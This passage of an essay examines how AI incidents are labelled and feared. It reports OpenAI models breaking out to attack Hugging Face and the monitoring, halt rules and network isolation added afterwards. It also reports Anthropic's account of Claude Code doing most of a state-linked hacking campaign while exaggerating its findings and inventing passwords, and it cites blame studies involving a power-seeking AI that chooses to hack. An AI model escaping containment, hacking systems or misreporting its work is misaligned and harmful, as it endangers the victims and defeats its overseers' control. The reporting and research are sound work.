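OpenAI responded faster than any legislature by changing its own practices. It paused some training in August to test and strengthen its security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI says if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also clarified who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it, which nobody seems to have settled before the tests resumed in July.

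OpenAI is also separating risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other internal networks, so one compromised program should not be enough for a model to escape. Eventually, it wants severe misbehaviour to trigger an automatic shutdown.

The rules on monitoring and alerts apply based on what a model does, so staff do not have to wait for an injury or work out whether an attacker was involved. They would have applied to the behaviour that an internal team saw in May. But OpenAI can relax the rules whenever it likes, unless it writes them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. California could enforce them if they were in that framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

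## The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025: how novelty affects public fear

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without a human attacker. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had described a hacking campaign in which people chose the targets and an AI model did most of the hacking. Journalists, officials and security researchers gave the campaign different names, depending on whether they stressed the people or the model.

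### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that probably worked for the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating it and closed the hackers' accounts. The company believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

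Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the hackers had to check what it told them.

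The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as the campaign. In the full version of its report, Anthropic applied it to "tactical" work, meaning the steps taken against a particular target. That excludes the software people had written beforehand to direct Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described writing that software as the hardest part of the operation.

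Anthropic also corrected its claim about speed. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second, which is still much faster than a person can work.

### Familiar tools, fewer people

Many security researchers thought the campaign looked ordinary. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, called the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had largely conceded this in its report, writing that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and that their own software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

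Other critics objected to the lack of evidence. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* quotes Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, who complained of "bold, speculative claims". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical evidence privately with other companies and research laboratories.

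Klein agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. In his view, the change was in how much labour it took, because the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, made a similar point in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks "trivial and not scary", but found it scary that an AI had largely coordinated them.

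Beaumont and Klein can both be right. Existing software might detect each of these intrusions, but a government whose hackers can each do the work of ten could attempt many more. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, raised a more serious objection. She told Live Science that existing scripts could have saved a similar amount of labour. If so, very little had changed. Anthropic could have answered her by publishing a comparison with a conventionally automated campaign, but it did not.

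### What journalists and officials called it

Most headlines combined an old noun, such as "attack" or "hacking", with a reference to AI. The BBC's headline and The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) presented people as the attackers and AI as their tool. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025) gave AI the main role. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) went furthest, saying Anthropic had discovered a "fully automated cyberattack", although Klein had said the attack was not fully automated.

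On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and the campaign gained three more names that day. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) called it a "Chinese AI cyberattack", while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) left AI out of the label. The committee's own announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), has the most careful wording in its title, "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous PRC Cyber Operation", but a few lines later it refers simply to an "autonomous attack".

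The opening speakers at the December hearing also started from different points, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Andy Ogles, the Republican chair, argued that AI was changing "the pace and character of cyber activity". Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, began with two decades of attacks by hostile states. He accepted that AI made attacks faster, but the remedy he stressed was a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats.

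### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring what makes some hazards more frightening than others. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. One scale ran from new risks to old ones. Others covered how much people could control the risk, whether it killed them one at a time or in large numbers, and whether they could think about it calmly.

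Some of these ratings rose and fell together, so Fischhoff and his colleagues summarised them with two factors. A hazard scored high on "dread" if people thought it catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. It scored high on "unknown" if they thought it new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later studies, lack of control was also part of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans and found much the same ranking of hazards and the same two factors. Their participants rated the risk of nuclear power at 64 and that of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill far more people.

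Slovic's explanation in *Perception of risk* (1987) is that people treat an accident partly as a signal of what may come next. A train crash that kills dozens causes little lasting alarm outside the victims' families, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. But a minor nuclear reactor accident can suggest that the experts do not understand their own technology and that a worse accident will follow. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

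Axios used this kind of reasoning in its article on the espionage campaign. The hackers had got into only a few organisations, and nobody had reported an injury, but Axios asked readers to imagine spies tampering with an American water system in a few clicks. Such alarm can be rational. Whether a small event deserves attention depends on whether it predicts larger ones, and the attack on Hugging Face the following July suggests that this one was worth noticing.

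The replication also gives some reason to doubt that newness frightens people by itself. Participants rated food colouring as one of the newest hazards and one of the least risky. They rated handguns the riskiest, though they considered them an old danger. Across all 30 hazards, newness correlated with dread at only 0.19, which could easily be chance, while lack of control correlated with dread at 0.70. The phrase "loss of control" may therefore be more frightening than "new kind of vulnerability", even though both are novel labels.

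That is a guess about AI, because the list contained no software. Participants in the risk group were told to consider the chance of dying, which is a poor guide to how they would feel about stolen data or a false invoice. They also rated whole technologies, not particular incidents. Nobody tested whether ratings changed when the same hazard was given a different name, and correlations between hazards cannot show that renaming one would change how much people fear it.

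*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies the same general method to AI, comparing the public's views with those of academic experts. It draws on research in which people tend to see useful technologies as safer. If so, someone who relies on an AI agent every day might worry less about its failures, however they are classified. But Fischhoff's participants and those in the replication showed no clear link between a hazard's benefits and its risks.

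### Does the wording change opinions?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems and asked for their views before and after. Half of these readers saw human-like descriptions of the systems, such as that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them" instead. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a comprehension test.

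The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including how responsible people held the user, the developer and the AI for a harm, and whether they feared that humans would lose control. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI could match human teachers.

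The articles about catastrophe changed some opinions among their 97 readers. Hou and colleagues reported this as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data and does not measure the size of a change. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had stayed the same, and opinions became more negative. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but that result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to users and developers, and it was inconclusive about loss of control.

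So the information in an article probably affects readers' opinions of AI more than a description of the software as thinking does. This is only indirect evidence about labels, since describing AI as human-like differs from claiming that a failure is new. The experiment also measured opinions right after a single reading, and someone who sees the word "rogue" in headlines for a year might react differently.

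### Who people blame when an AI hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the events instead of the style. In five online experiments, British and American participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100 in scenarios where somebody loses money because an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts. In the first experiment, 50 people blamed the AI more than its user if the user had only asked it to make money. The table gives the average ratings from the next two experiments, which each recruited about 160 people. The effect size is the gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied among participants. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

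| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human ordered the hack and the AI carried it out | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI sought power and chose to hack | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |
| The AI ordered the hack and the human carried it out | 57 | 87 | 0.73 |
| The AI asked for money and the human chose to hack | 25 | 94 | 1.80 |

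An AI that chose to hack received 74 points of blame, while a human who made the same choice received 94. The gap was much wider when each followed an order to hack, with the AI receiving 47 and the human 87. The human and AI versions come from separate experiments, so small differences between the groups might account for part of these gaps. People also blamed a power-seeking AI no more than one that chose a criminal way to carry out an innocent request, which is surprising if one expects stories of rogue AI to provoke special condemnation.

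Based on this evidence, most people would put the espionage campaign in the first row, because the hackers chose the targets and wanted the break-ins. A headline about an "autonomous attack" makes readers more likely to put it in the second row, where people blame the human much less. That change would suit the hackers, and perhaps also Anthropic's critics, who would rather discuss the model.

Adding another party changed the ratings too. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people that the AI's developer had either skipped a safety test or ignored its results. Participants held the developer strongly responsible in both versions. With the developer involved, they blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same. In the fifth experiment, also with 160 people, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried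 it out. For an innocent request, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The user had done exactly the same thing, so the drop seems to come almost entirely from how the AI was described. A company that describes its agent as separate parts may unintentionally make its customer look less guilty.

People can assign blame differently when the situation is less clear. In the interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants found fault with the human user in every scenario, often for not walking away or switching to another AI. Some blamed the programmer, whom they saw as the original cause of the system's behavior.

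Blaming a machine does not settle who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot. Its review of earlier research describes an experiment in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Another found that people saw more wrongdoing by the AI in stories of real failures, but not more by the company, programmers or users behind it. A jury that has to divide damages among people and companies may therefore assign responsibility differently from a newspaper reader who can simply blame the AI.

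Machines seem to provoke less outrage than people do, as well as less blame. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. The result may not apply to a theft of data or money, since people's anger at a theft does not depend on the thief being prejudiced.

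### Panic and complacency

People who dislike novel labels fear that such labels cause panic and then bad laws. After Anthropic's announcement, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless Congress made regulating it a priority "tomorrow". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played" by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ogles was similarly alarmed, telling the hearing, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," as quoted in IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

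The campaign caused real alarm, but there is little sign that it led to a bad law. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and a year later its main bills on advanced AI were still proposals. Public concern about AI also seems to have been fairly steady since 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was 50% in 2025, despite two more years of reported failures. The 2025 survey preceded the espionage campaign and covered AI in general, so it doesn't rule out a reaction to this incident.

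*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. It argues that the press, officials and other institutions can strengthen or weaken people's reactions to a hazard. Anthropic's report went through both processes in a few days, as Axios dropped the report's qualifications and Beaumont dismissed its findings.

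The opposite fear is that a familiar label makes people complacent. Fox-Glassman and Weber found some support for this. Their participants thought handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average considered the present level of risk about acceptable, and they felt much the same about smoking. But familiarity evidently does not guarantee acceptance, since participants wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, even though they rated them about as old a risk as handguns and smoking.

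There is better evidence of complacency among professionals. OpenAI let its tests resume in July 2026 after treating the server crash as an ordinary security problem. Beaumont's label carries a similar risk for companies defending against espionage, because fifty familiar intrusions a week could overwhelm a security team that can investigate five.

Research on blame and outrage also complicates the assumption behind both fears that a novel label is the more alarming choice. Telling people that an AI chose to commit a crime may make them more worried about AI but less angry with the person or company behind it. A firm that wants to avoid blame could then prefer "our agent behaved unexpectedly" to "our staff were careless", even if the first sounds more frightening.

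No experiment seems to have compared how people react to the same incident when it is called "phishing" and when it is called "AI agent failure". The false $40,000 invoice would suit such a test. Researchers could change only the label and ask participants how worried they were, whom they blamed and what they wanted done, such as passing new laws. They would need to ask about each separately, because the existing studies give no reason to expect all three to change together.
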